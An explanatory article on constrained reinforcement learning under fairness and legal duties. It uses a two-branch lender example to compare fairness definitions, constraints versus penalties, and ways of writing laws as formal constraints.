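# Constrained reinforcement learning under fairness and legal requirements

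## The basic notions, with a lender as example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, records the results, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program must also keep some other measured quantity within a limit while it maximises its reward. That quantity may be physical, such as a robot's distance from a wall, or social, such as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a loan. Limits on social quantities often come from a law, a regulator or a court.

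The subject matters most for systems that keep changing their decisions after release. A lender or an advertising platform can measure the results of its decisions every day and adjust the next day's decisions. Whether it can do this and still meet its legal duties depends on law, measurement and mathematics. This section begins with the mathematics, which needs only a few terms.

### States, actions and rewards

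The standard model of a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system is in some *state*, which includes everything about the situation that bears on the choice. For a loan, this might be the applicant's credit file and the lender's cash position. The system takes an *action* (approve, refuse, or offer a smaller sum) and receives a *reward*, a single number for how well that step went. It then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. "Markov" means that the past affects this probability only through the current state.

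A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. It may be a table, a formula or a neural network with millions of parameters. It may also involve chance, approving 70% of the applicants with a given file, say, and refusing the rest at random. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over time. Most writers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

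$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9 and monthly steps, a profit of 100 a year from now counts as about 28 today. If the designers discount harms in the same way, an injury that takes years to build up will hardly count.

The system has to learn because nobody knows the probabilities in advance. It uses experience to estimate either the probabilities or a good policy directly. Its *regret* is the reward it loses while learning, compared with the best policy it could have followed.

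### A reward to maximise and costs to limit

An ordinary MDP has one number to maximise. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treated a controller with several aims at once, such as short delays and high throughput. The formulation there picks out one cost to minimise and puts an upper limit on each of the others. Later writers mostly maximise a reward instead, which changes a sign and nothing else. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy π and $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of the i-th cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

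$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $d_i$ is the limit on cost i. In words: among the policies that keep every cost within its limit, find the one with the highest return.

A set of constraints is *feasible* if at least one policy satisfies all of them. The definition of a CMDP does not guarantee feasibility, and two legal duties that are each reasonable alone may leave no policy that satisfies both.

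Constraints can also make randomness necessary in the best policy. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy without randomness. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example where this fails once there is a constraint. In the left state, the system can stay, which scores 0 on both the reward and a second measure, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on the second measure. In the right state, it can only stay, which scores 1 on both. The average of the second measure may not fall below zero. Suppose that only the next step counts and that the system starts on the left with probability 3/4. Always moving right from there breaks the constraint, while never moving satisfies it and earns 0.25 on average. Moving with probability 1/3 brings the second measure's average to exactly zero and earns 0.5,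 so the best permitted policy is random. The post points out that such a policy is hard to sell to customers, who will want to know who is responsible for the result.

Fairness fits into this framework if it can be written as a cost. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which is motivated partly by bank loans, does this by requiring that the returns of any two social groups differ by no more than a small tolerance. Because the limit is on the absolute difference, it amounts to two constraints, one for each group that might have the higher return.

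### Two branches and a limit

The running example is a small lender with two branches, A and B, each serving one demographic group. Every month the lender chooses an approval rate between 0 and 1 for each branch, *a* in A and *b* in B. Monthly profit, in arbitrary units of money, is 1.2*a* − *a*² in A and 0.8*b* − *b*² in B.

The formulas have this shape because lenders rank applicants by a score and approve from the top. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit drew up in discussion with a group of banks, gives the example of a lender that automatically approves anyone with a score of 700 or more, rejects anyone below 600, and reviews the people in between more closely. Choosing an approval rate therefore means choosing a cut-off score, and the lender raises *a* by accepting lower scores in A. The first loans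 go to the safest borrowers and earn the most. Each further loan is riskier, and past some point it loses money.

That point comes sooner in B. This might reflect a real difference in income, and it might also reflect how little the lender knows about B's applicants compared with A's. FinRegLab estimates that about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, with low-income people, young adults and households of color overrepresented among them. The two formulas don't distinguish between these explanations, although a court might care a great deal which is true.

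Without a fairness rule, the lender picks a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. It earns 0.36 in A and 0.16 in B, for a total of 0.52, and the *disparity* (the measured difference between groups in a rate or an outcome) is 0.2. Suppose a new rule limits the gap between the two rates to 0.1, a figure invented for this example. The lender's current rates break the rule. Many other pairs satisfy it, including a = b = 0, where the lender rejects everyone and earns nothing. Finding the permitted pair that earns the most involves turning the limit into a weighted penalty on profit, which requires additional mathematical tools.

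In CMDP terms, the action is the pair (*a*, *b*), the reward is the month's profit, the cost is the gap and the limit is 0.1. There is only one state, because every month starts the same whatever the lender did before. A policy is therefore a pair of numbers, and the pair that is best for one month is also best for the return. This simplifies the example but misrepresents real lending, where people whom a lender refuses this year have no repayment record with it next year. FinRegLab describes the resulting cycle, in which communities with less access to credit have lower scores on average, and those scores become part of the data from which developers build the next models. The example will therefore later need to include time and a population that changes in response to *a* and *b*.

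### Constraint, penalty, preference

If the lender's programmers subtract a charge for the gap from the profit and have the program maximise what remains, the charge is a penalty rather than a constraint. A constraint rules out a pair of rates with a gap of 0.2 however much it earns, whereas a penalty allows that pair, and the program will keep any part of the gap that adds more to profit than the charge subtracts. Bista gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a crash, which does not rule out crashing if the crash makes it possible to gain more than 100 in reward.

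The size of the charge is a *utility weight*, the number that sets how much one aim counts against another when they are added into a single score. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. One practical reason is that programmers can't tell from a weight what gap it will produce, so they have to try one value after another. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a neural network had to work without at least half of its parameters, and they needed seven complete training runs to find a suitable weight. A method that works with the limit directly can solve the same problem in one run.

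The other part bears more closely on law. "The gap is at most 0.1" is a claim about the lender that an outsider can check. A lender that raises the limit to 0.15 loosens the requirement openly, while one that lowers a penalty weight also loosens it, but the change can pass for routine tuning. This seems right, though it assumes that somebody has set a limit and that somebody can measure the gap. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint which holds on the training data may fail on new data.

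A lender has a preference, rather than a legal duty, when it would like its branches to look alike, other things being equal, but is not accountable to anyone if they don't. A fixed weight is a good way to express a preference. Penalties and preferences are easily confused because both appear in the code as a weighted term in a sum, and only the accompanying documents show that a penalty stands in for a legal duty.

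Weights need not stay fixed, however. A *multiplier* is a constraint's utility weight, which an algorithm raises while the constraint is broken and lowers when there is slack. Bista describes it as a price of violation that the system learns. The limit remains part of the problem, and the weight is only a means of enforcing it.

### Bayes' rule

Besides its weights, a system can revise its beliefs as results come in: how likely B's borrowers are to repay, for instance, or which group a customer belongs to. Bayes' rule for doing so takes one line:

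$$P(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid h)\, P(h)}{P(\text{data})}$$

Here h is a hypothesis. The *prior*, P(h), is the probability of h before the data arrive, and the *posterior*, P(h | data), is its probability afterwards.

A company that holds no record of its customers' race can still use Bayes' rule to estimate racial disparities from surnames and postcodes. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does this for advertisements. As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and that 4 in every 1,000 members of group B live in a certain postcode, compared with 1 in every 1,000 other people. For someone with that surname at that postcode, the probability of belonging to group B rises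 from 0.30 to (0.30 × 4) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1), or about 0.63. This calculation assumes that surname and postcode are unrelated within each group, which is at best roughly true.

### What "adjusting" can mean

People who call a deployed system adaptive may mean any of three arrangements, and many arguments about such systems go wrong because the speakers mean different ones.

FinRegLab reports that banks develop their underwriting models by *periodic retraining*. Staff gather new data, fit a new model, test it and replace the old one, and the model does not change between replacements. FinRegLab sees an advantage in this slowness, because staff can analyse what has changed in the data and complete their compliance checks before each new version goes live. The lender with two branches might re-estimate the 1.2 and the 0.8 once a year and set new approval rates.

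In *live updating*, the system revises its own multipliers or beliefs while it operates, without such pauses. (The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in the glossary entry *continuous learning (1)*, uses the term "continuous learning" for ongoing incremental training during operation.) The lender's program might raise the weight on the gap after every day on which the gap was above 0.1, or revise its estimate of repayment in B with each instalment that comes in. This way, it can respond quickly to new conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Machine Learning in Consumer Lending* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, lists automatic updating among the possible benefits of machine learning in lending, and models that evolve without oversight among the risks. According to FinRegLab, banks have so far made little use of live-updating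 models in credit underwriting because they worry that they could not manage the risks effectively.

The remaining possibility is a *fixed policy that reacts to a running measurement*. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on and off all day under the same rule. Meta's system for housing advertisements works the same way. As Timmaraju and colleagues describe it, the engineers trained the policy on past data and then held it fixed. When a housing advertisement competes for a place on someone's screen, the policy takes in a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of how far the people who have seen the advertisement differ, by group, from the people eligible to see it. It then raises the bid for that advertisement or leaves it alone. Fresh measurements arrive periodically, so the policy may treat the same advertisement differently on Monday and on Thursday, although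 its parameters have not changed. In MDP terms, the measured disparity is part of the state. The lender could do something similar with a standing instruction to lower the cut-off in B by ten points whenever the gap over the past thirty days exceeds 0.1.

Many systems described as adaptive use a fixed policy of this kind. An examiner deciding whether to approve a fixed policy can test it before release against the whole range of measurements it might meet, and the same policy will still be in use next month, even if the world around it has changed. With live updating, next month's policy depends on data that nobody has seen yet, so the examiner has to judge the updating procedure instead. A company can also combine the two approaches by retraining a fixed policy every quarter.

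Adjustment after release has three known problems, which affect some arrangements more than others. *Drift* is change over time in the population, the data or the effects of actions, so a policy that kept within its limit on last year's applicants may exceed it on this year's. *Instability* occurs when multipliers overshoot and swing back and forth, or when requirements conflict so badly that no policy satisfies them all and the weights never settle. *Loss of interpretability* means that, as a system keeps revising its weights and beliefs, the lender finds it harder to explain a particular decision to a rejected applicant or a regulator.

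## Fairness written as a limit on a policy

The lender's rule, which limits the gap between two approval rates to 0.1, is one of many ways to write fairness so that a program can check it. Another rule might compare only the applicants who would have repaid, set a floor for whichever branch does worse, or compare individual decisions and ignore the groups. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, survey at least eight families of definition, including some from welfare economics and some from engineers who allocate capacity on computer networks. Researchers have mostly studied fairness in one-off classification, and *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) still describes the work on repeated decisions as limited by comparison.

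### Equal rates and equal opportunity

A loan is worth one thing to the bank and another to the borrower, so Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, score each decision twice. The ordinary reward measures how well the bank does. A separate quantity ρ measures how well the applicant does, and in their loan example it is 1 for an offer and 0 for a refusal. A policy π satisfies *demographic parity* if the average of ρ is the same in both groups:

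$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho \mid A] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho \mid B]$$

The average covers all the steps of the process, with later steps discounted by γ. Exact equality is out of reach for a program that has to estimate these averages, so Wen and colleagues also allow a tolerance ε:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho \mid A] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho \mid B]\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1 and a single state, this is the lender's rule, |*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.1.

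*Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison among qualified people only. In lending these are the people who would repay:

$$P_\pi(\text{approve} \mid \text{would repay}, A) = P_\pi(\text{approve} \mid \text{would repay}, B)$$

Suppose that each branch has 100 applicants. In A, 80 of them would repay, and the lender's 60 approvals include 56 of those 80. In B, 50 would repay, and the 40 approvals include 35 of them. The lender then approves 70% of the good borrowers in each branch. It satisfies equal opportunity exactly, with the same rates of 0.6 and 0.4 that break its limit on the gap. (Several fairness criteria provably cannot hold together in general.)

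Equal opportunity is harder to measure, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the training data show who was qualified. A real lender would have to estimate this for refused applicants, perhaps with the same model whose fairness is in question.

Either rule can change the best policy. Wen and colleagues prove that in some MDPs no policy satisfies demographic parity, and that in others the best fair policy has to be random. A fair policy always exists when the benefit is the offer itself, since the bank can approve everyone with the same probability regardless of their file. If there are finitely many states and actions and nobody changes group, an algorithm can find the best fair policy exactly in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed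 power of the problem's size. Wen and colleagues also simulated a loan market in which a refusal could make a person less likely to repay later. A program that ignored this effect learned unfair policies, while one designed for the worst possible change in the applicants was fair but performed poorly.

### Equal returns

Two groups may get different results from the same decision, and a comparison of approval rates will miss this. Song and colleagues therefore apply their tolerance to the whole return:

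$$\big|\,J_i(\pi_i) - J_j(\pi_j)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $J_i(\pi_i)$ is group i's expected return under its policy $\pi_i$, given the group's distribution of starting states and its transition probabilities. The formula allows a separate policy for each group, which carries legal risk in lending. The rule's effect also depends on what the reward measures. If the reward were the lender's profit, the rule would push the lender to earn as much from B (now 0.16) as from A (now 0.36), which would benefit no borrower.

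Song and colleagues require the limit to hold for several rewards at once, and one of their experiments shows why. Two simulated groups with different odds of making progress swim along a river of seven states. One task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the far end, and another gives the same reward for swimming past the third state. An earlier algorithm, trained to be fair on the first task, significantly broke the limit on the second, even though both require swimming in the same direction. Similarly, a lender that equalised approval rates could still offer the two groups very different interest rates.

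### The worst-off group

A policy can meet a limit on a gap equally well by helping one group or by holding back the other. Suppose the lender moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4). The gap falls to 0.1 and profit falls from 0.52 to 0.51, because the lender makes fewer loans to A and no more to B. If it moves to (0.6, 0.5) instead, the gap is also 0.1 and profit is also 0.51, but B gets more loans and A loses none.

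Welfare-based definitions favour (0.6, 0.5). Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give each of g groups its own return, v₁ to v_g, and maximise a single function of them all. One family of such functions is the power mean:

$$W_p(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

The power mean of the groups' returns is the plain average when p = 1 and approaches the return of the worst-off group as p falls towards minus infinity. The Gini family ranks the groups from worst to best and gives the worse-off ones larger weights. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, two groups with approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, while two groups with rates of 0.5 score 0.50.

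These objectives become constraints when someone sets a minimum return for every group. If each approval rate must be at least 0.5, the most profitable pair is (0.6, 0.5). Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, give a general argument for focusing on the lowest return. A policy that maximizes it leaves every group at least as well off as it would be under any policy that gives all groups the same return.

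Cousins and colleagues acknowledge, though, that this approach, taken to the extreme, can devote all resources to a group that is very hard to help. They think society should choose among welfare functions, rather than algorithm designers. Most existing methods need that choice before training and require complete retraining if it changes, according to *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) proposes first computing a range of trade-offs between performance and fairness, then letting the people concerned pick one.

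### Never preferring a worse option to a better one

A rule can also compare the options open to the decision-maker at one moment, without averaging over groups at all. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper whose title the later survey shares, took this approach. An option might be one applicant or a whole pool of them. Write Q\*(s, x) for the return from choosing option x in state s and making the best possible choices ever after. A learning algorithm is fair if, with high probability, at every step and for every pair of options,

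$$Q^*(s,x) \ge Q^*(s,y) \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{choose } x) \ge P(\text{choose } y).$$

The algorithm may never favour a worse option, and it must give two equally good options equal chances. This is a weak requirement. Jabbari and colleagues point out that an employer could satisfy it by hiring from group A whenever A's candidates are better and tossing a coin whenever B's are better. "Better" means better for the decision-maker's long-run reward, so at least one optimal policy always meets the requirement. A lender that already knew everything about its applicants would lose no profit by complying, whereas demographic parity can cost it money.

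The loss in performance comes entirely from having to learn. To show how large this loss can be, Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of states, like a corridor of n rooms. Every room has two doors, one to the next room and one back to the start. Each room gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1, and the algorithm has to learn which. If the last room gives 1, going forward is better in every room. If it gives 0.5, the two doors are equally good, and a fair algorithm must use them equally often.

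The algorithm cannot rule out that the doors are equal until it has visited the last room, so it has to toss a fair coin in every room. It reaches the last room only after n − 1 heads in a row, which takes 2ⁿ − 2 tosses on average. For 20 rooms that is about a million tosses, or some 87,000 years for a lender that makes one decision a month. An algorithm free to keep walking forward would arrive in 19 steps. With k doors in each room, the time grows like kⁿ, exponentially in the number of states, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs only polynomial time.

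Jabbari and colleagues studied two ways to loosen the rule. *Approximate-choice fairness* lets the better option's probability be lower than the worse one's by up to a small amount α. This allows only a slight bias in the choice between them, and learning still takes exponential time. *Approximate-action fairness* ignores small differences in quality by requiring x to be at least as likely as y only if Q\*(s, x) is greater than Q\*(s, y) by more than α.

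That change works because of discounting. From the start of a long corridor, a prize many rooms away adds less than α to the return, so the two doors count as nearly equal and the algorithm may use either. It has to choose evenly only until it has looked far enough ahead to estimate each option's value with an error well below α. The paper's algorithm, Fair-E³, gets these estimates by taking random walks of a fixed length from unfamiliar states. It then drops every option that appears to be more than α worse than the best and plans freely among the rest. The time it needs is polynomial in the number of states.

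The learning time is still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), and Jabbari and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid that. With two options, the relevant factor is roughly 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, when γ = 0.9, and roughly 2¹⁰⁰ when γ = 0.99. Theorists usually treat γ as a constant, but a lender that wants to account for effects years ahead needs a γ close to 1, so the polynomial result is of little use to it. The corridor example is a worst case, and real lending may be much easier to learn.

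The definition also conflicts with the way many programs explore. To learn quickly, they favour the options they have least data on, in case those turn out to be good. Deng and colleagues add a reward bonus for such options and give every type of applicant at least a small chance of approval. Under the rule of Jabbari and colleagues, it is unfair to favour an option over a better one because it is unfamiliar. They require fairness during learning because the people on whom a program learns would otherwise be harmed, especially if the learning never ends, as with live updating.

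### Every month or on average

Suppose the lender's gap alternates monthly between +0.2 and −0.2, starting at +0.2 in January. The gap breaks the limit of 0.1 every month, but its average over the year is zero, and the discounted average that Wen and colleagues use is about 0.01 with γ = 0.9. A program with a limit on the average would accept this policy.

Deng and colleagues rule it out by requiring parity at each step h separately:

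$$P_\pi(\text{approve at step } h \mid A) = P_\pi(\text{approve at step } h \mid B) \quad \text{for every } h$$

They treat equal opportunity the same way, and in both cases allow a tolerance while the program is learning. A compromise would be to drop the sign of each month's gap before averaging. The table compares these measures over twelve months for three invented patterns.

| Pattern of monthly gaps | Largest gap in any month | Size of the average gap | Average size of the gap |
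|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 and −0.2 in alternation | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Steady +0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One month at +0.6, the rest at 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A limit on the average absolute gap catches the alternating pattern but still allows a single very bad month. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, found a similar problem in a simulated health-subsidy programme with ten steps and a limit of 4 on the difference in benefit between two people. The policy they trained with a limit on the average difference met that limit but exceeded 4 at some steps, while the policy with a limit at every step stayed below 4 throughout.

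A limit on every step seems right for loans, because someone who applies once, in February, gains nothing from her group's advantage in January. A limit on the total makes more sense when the same people return repeatedly, as with advertisements. With monthly steps, however, the figures for each step are noisy. If each branch has 50 applicants a month and each applicant has an even chance of approval, the measured gap will exceed 0.1 by luck alone in more than a quarter of months.

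Limits at every step also make the computation harder. Wen and colleagues can use a linear program, in which the unknowns are only added together, but Deng and colleagues' problems also contain products of unknowns. With equal opportunity, for instance, earlier decisions affect how many qualified people each group has at a given step, so comparing the two approval rates means multiplying one unknown by another. No known method solves every large problem of this type quickly, and Deng and colleagues rely on approximations.

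### Turning principles into costs

SCALES is a framework for writing rival principles of fairness as CMDPs so that people can compare the resulting policies. Balakrishnan and colleagues divide each principle into up to three parts. One part goes into the reward, such as when the program favours the worst-off person by maximising the smallest individual reward instead of the sum of everyone's rewards. Another part is a cost that the program can calculate from records of what happened. For example, the principle that people should receive rewards in proportion to their contributions becomes a limit on the difference between two people's ratios of reward to contribution.

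The remaining part is causal. It requires a model of what affects what: in the subsidy example, gender affects health, and health affects the decision. The program uses the model to work out what would happen if a person's gender were different and everything that follows from gender changed accordingly. It then limits the size of the effect:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ if gender were } z_1] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ if gender were } z_0]\,\big| < d$$

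This is *procedural* fairness if Y is the decision and *outcome* fairness if Y is the benefit that people end up with. The designers can write an individual version of the rule by calculating the effect for someone with given other characteristics, or a group version by averaging the effect over the population. They can also restrict the rule to particular routes, for example by forbidding gender to affect the decision directly but allowing an effect through health. The lender could likewise distinguish refusing people because of their group from refusing them because of their income.

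Several fairness principles fit poorly into an ordinary CMDP, which assigns a cost to each step based on the state, the action and the next state. A gap between groups, or the causal effect of gender, depends on the whole policy, including how it treats other people. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a standard solver that assumes per-step costs. It worked in their case studies, but they warn that it may perform worse elsewhere. The causal principles also require a correct causal model, with no hidden factor that influences two of its variables. Two experts who disagree about whether gender may legitimately affect lending decisions through income would write different constraints for the same lender.

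Some fairness rules are easiest to satisfy by refusing everyone. In the single-step version of the subsidy example, subsidising a woman cost the government more than subsidising a man, and the policy with the highest reward almost always subsidised men and never women. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried five fairness principles, and under at least three of them the program denied the subsidy to both sexes. It clearly helped women only under group outcome fairness, where it subsidised them more often than men and the total reward fell by about 20%.

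Rules of the form "if this, then that" cause a different difficulty. Suppose the lender must approve at least 45% of applicants in B if it approves more than half in A. A program that improves its policy in small steps may settle at (0.5, 0.4), with a profit of 0.51, because raising *a* slightly would break the rule and raising *b* slightly would lose money. The pair (0.6, 0.45) earns more, 0.5175, but the program would have to accept a lower profit on the way there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, note that such rules can split the permitted policies into separate regions, which defeats ordinary step-by-step methods. Their algorithm randomly chooses which half of the rule to enforce, and it satisfied such rules more often than existing methods did in simulations of medical supplies and pesticide spraying.

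### Groups within groups

A lender can approve applicants at the same rate in two branches, and men and women at the same rate overall, while treating the women of one branch badly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply at each branch, A and B. The lender approves 60 men and 40 women in A, and 40 men and 60 women in B. The approval rate is 50% in both branches and for both sexes, yet the rate for women is 20 percentage points lower in A than in B.

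Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical, because d yes-or-no attributes give up to 2^d groups, which is over a million for twenty attributes. Eaton and colleagues set a minimum return for every such group and look for the policy with the highest total return that meets all the minimums.

One method treats the search for a fair policy as a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner proposes a policy. The regulator looks for groups that are doing badly under the learner's policies and increases the weight on their rewards. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the new weights to find its next policy. Averaged over many rounds, the policies and weights come close to an equilibrium, where neither player could gain much by changing strategy.

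The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 20 attributes to 21 doubles the number of groups but adds only a fixed amount to the logarithm. The result holds if the learner can solve each ordinary problem and the regulator can find the worst-treated group without listing them all. For problems with very many states, the groups must also have a certain structure, as groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes do.

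The game outputs a mixture of policies, and the floors hold on average across the mixture. One policy may treat a group very badly while another makes up for it, much like the lender's alternating months. Eaton and colleagues suggest fixing this by counting shortfalls below the floor and giving no credit for returns above it.

The experiment tests much less than the theory covers. A program moves around a network whose nodes fall into three groups according to their number of connections, and it earns up to 0.3 per step if it stays with the best-connected nodes. With a floor of 0.04 for each group, the method brought all three above the floor within a few rounds. Higher floors made the groups more equal but lowered the total. The three groups do not overlap, and the experiment uses a simpler version of the algorithm without the guarantee on speed, so it is weak evidence of how the method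 would handle a million overlapping groups. A small lender with 500 applicants and ten yes-or-no attributes would also have too few people to fill even half of the 1,024 exact combinations.

### Individuals behind the average

Even when people are divided into finer groups, each group is still described by an average, and two groups with the same average can be treated very differently. Everyone in one group might receive a benefit of 50, while in another, half the people receive 100 and the rest nothing. Chen and Marrero (2025), in *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, work with the whole distribution of returns, not only the average, with medical decisions as a motivating case. The distribution shows the difference between the two groups, but not which people in the second group should have received the 100.

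In FAReL's tests on hiring and fraud detection, fairness between groups did not guarantee fairness between individuals, or the reverse. A lender with two branches, A and B, could approve half the applicants in each by drawing lots. The gap in approval rates would be zero, but a reliable borrower would have the same chance of a loan as someone almost certain to default. The lender could also approve the most reliable half in A and the least reliable half in B, and the gap would still be zero.

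An observer cannot always tell from one decision whether a policy is fair. Cousins and colleagues give the example of a choice between an action that benefits only one group and an action that benefits only the other. The best policy for the worst-off group is to choose each with probability 1/2. Either action could come from that policy or from one that always favours the same group. To distinguish between these policies, a refused applicant would need to know the probabilities behind the decision, which she cannot learn from her own refusal or her group's approval rate.

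## Legal duties written as constraints

The lender's limit of 0.1 is already a number, but many legal duties don't specify one. Some do, such as "Drive below 30 miles per hour", which translates directly into a constraint because a program can compare the measured speed with the limit at every step. Lawyers call this kind of law a *bright-line rule*. A *standard*, such as a duty to take reasonable care or to have a business justification for a practice, leaves whoever judges the case afterwards to decide where the limit lies. To write a standard as a constraint, someone has to set that limit before the program makes decisions.

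A numerical limit gives outsiders something to check and lets the lender know where it stands before anyone sues. The main drawback is that a fixed limit, such as 0.1, leaves no room for an explanation that never occurred to the legislature, which a judge applying a standard could accept. Even bright-line rules often depend on a standard. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, gives the example of a solid line along the middle of a road. Drivers generally may not overtake there, but they may be allowed to if a stationary vehicle blocks the way and passing it is safe, so someone still has to decide what "safe" means.

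### Causes, foresight and intent

Ashton sorts laws by what a learning program would need in order to obey them. A speed limit forbids a state of the world, and most research on safe reinforcement learning has dealt with limits of this type. Other laws forbid a state only if the accused caused it. For example, the UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, but markets can become disorderly without the algorithm. Some laws forbid a course of conduct, such as careless driving, and others forbid a course of conduct with a particular result, such as causing death by careless driving. There are also laws against steps towards a harm that may never happen, as with attempted murder.

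An ordinary CMDP handles most of these badly, because it assigns a cost to each step separately and careless driving may not be visible in any single step. Designers can add a state variable that records whether a forbidden sequence has occurred, but the number of states grows quickly when there are many such laws. Ashton concludes that a lawful policy generally needs a memory of past states and actions, a model that predicts what will follow, and a causal model that separates the program's effects from everyone else's. Much of reinforcement learning uses no such models and learns which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict their outcomes.

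The lender's constraint limits the gap to 0.1, whatever the cause. The gap might widen because the lender changed a cut-off score, or because a factory near branch B closed and applicants' incomes fell. The constraint is therefore stricter here than a law that covers only gaps the lender causes.

Intent is harder still. Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a state if it desires that state and its action foreseeably causes it. Many learning programs assign a value to every state, so an examiner could in principle read off what such a program "desires". Recklessness and negligence, the lower levels of fault, depend on foreseeability instead. A *subjective* test is based on what the accused actually foresaw, and a program without a predictive model foresaw nothing. An *objective* test is based on how likely an outsider would judge the outcome to be. Ashton notes that the objective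 test is useful because a program is not excused by having learned a false picture of the world.

Ashton, a computer scientist, warns that a definition of intent for programs must match what a court would accept, which is difficult because lawyers have deliberately left the concept undefined. Foreseeability is easier to apply to the lender itself. A company that measures its approval gap every month will struggle to argue that it could not foresee one, even if its program could not.

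### Obligations in a formal language

Programmers need some way to write down rules that involve time, probability and duty. *Temporal logic* adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and some versions add probabilities. In one of these, the lender could require a 95% chance that the gap stays within its limit in every one of the next twelve months:

$$P_{\ge 0.95}\big[\,\Box^{\le 12}\ (\text{gap} \le 0.1)\,\big]$$

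The box means "always", here for twelve steps. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) explains that deontic logic classifies norms as obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Deontic logic can therefore express the difference between what a system does and what it ought to do.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine the two. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. It moves on a grid, and each move succeeds with a probability of 70%; otherwise the wind pushes it in another direction. The hospital gives a reward of 10 and every other square costs 1, so the best policy takes the shortest route, which passes a children's playground. The designers add an obligation:

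$$\otimes\big[\,\alpha\ \textit{s-stit}:\ P_{\ge 0.75}(\neg \Diamond\ \textit{playground})\,\big]$$

The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and ¬ means "not", so the inner part of the formula requires a chance of at least 75% that the drone never enters the playground. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that", the *s* stands for "strategic", and ⊗ marks an obligation. The whole formula means that the drone, α, ought to follow a policy that ensures this. The probability is not discounted, so entering the playground late in the flight counts as much as entering it early, whereas a CMDP with discounted costs would count a late entry less.

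To meet the obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from the policy with the highest reward and compute its probability of avoiding the playground. If the probability is below 0.75, the algorithm adjusts the policy in the direction that raises it fastest. Otherwise, it adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the reward fastest. It repeats the check after each adjustment. The original policy had an expected return of 142. The adjusted one reached almost 120, with the probability of avoidance fluctuating around 0.75. A simpler method, which always followed the average of the two directions, pushed the probability close to 1 but reduced the return to below 110. The alternating method gets more reward because it keeps the probability close to the limit, which also means the probability sometimes falls slightly below 0.75.

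Exceptions show why Ashton asks for memory. In a variant, the drone may cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. A policy that used the checkpoint had a return below 40, far worse than avoiding the playground. The policy chose its moves by location alone, so the drone could not switch to the short route after the inspection. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that visiting the checkpoint would have been better if the policy could have changed at that point.

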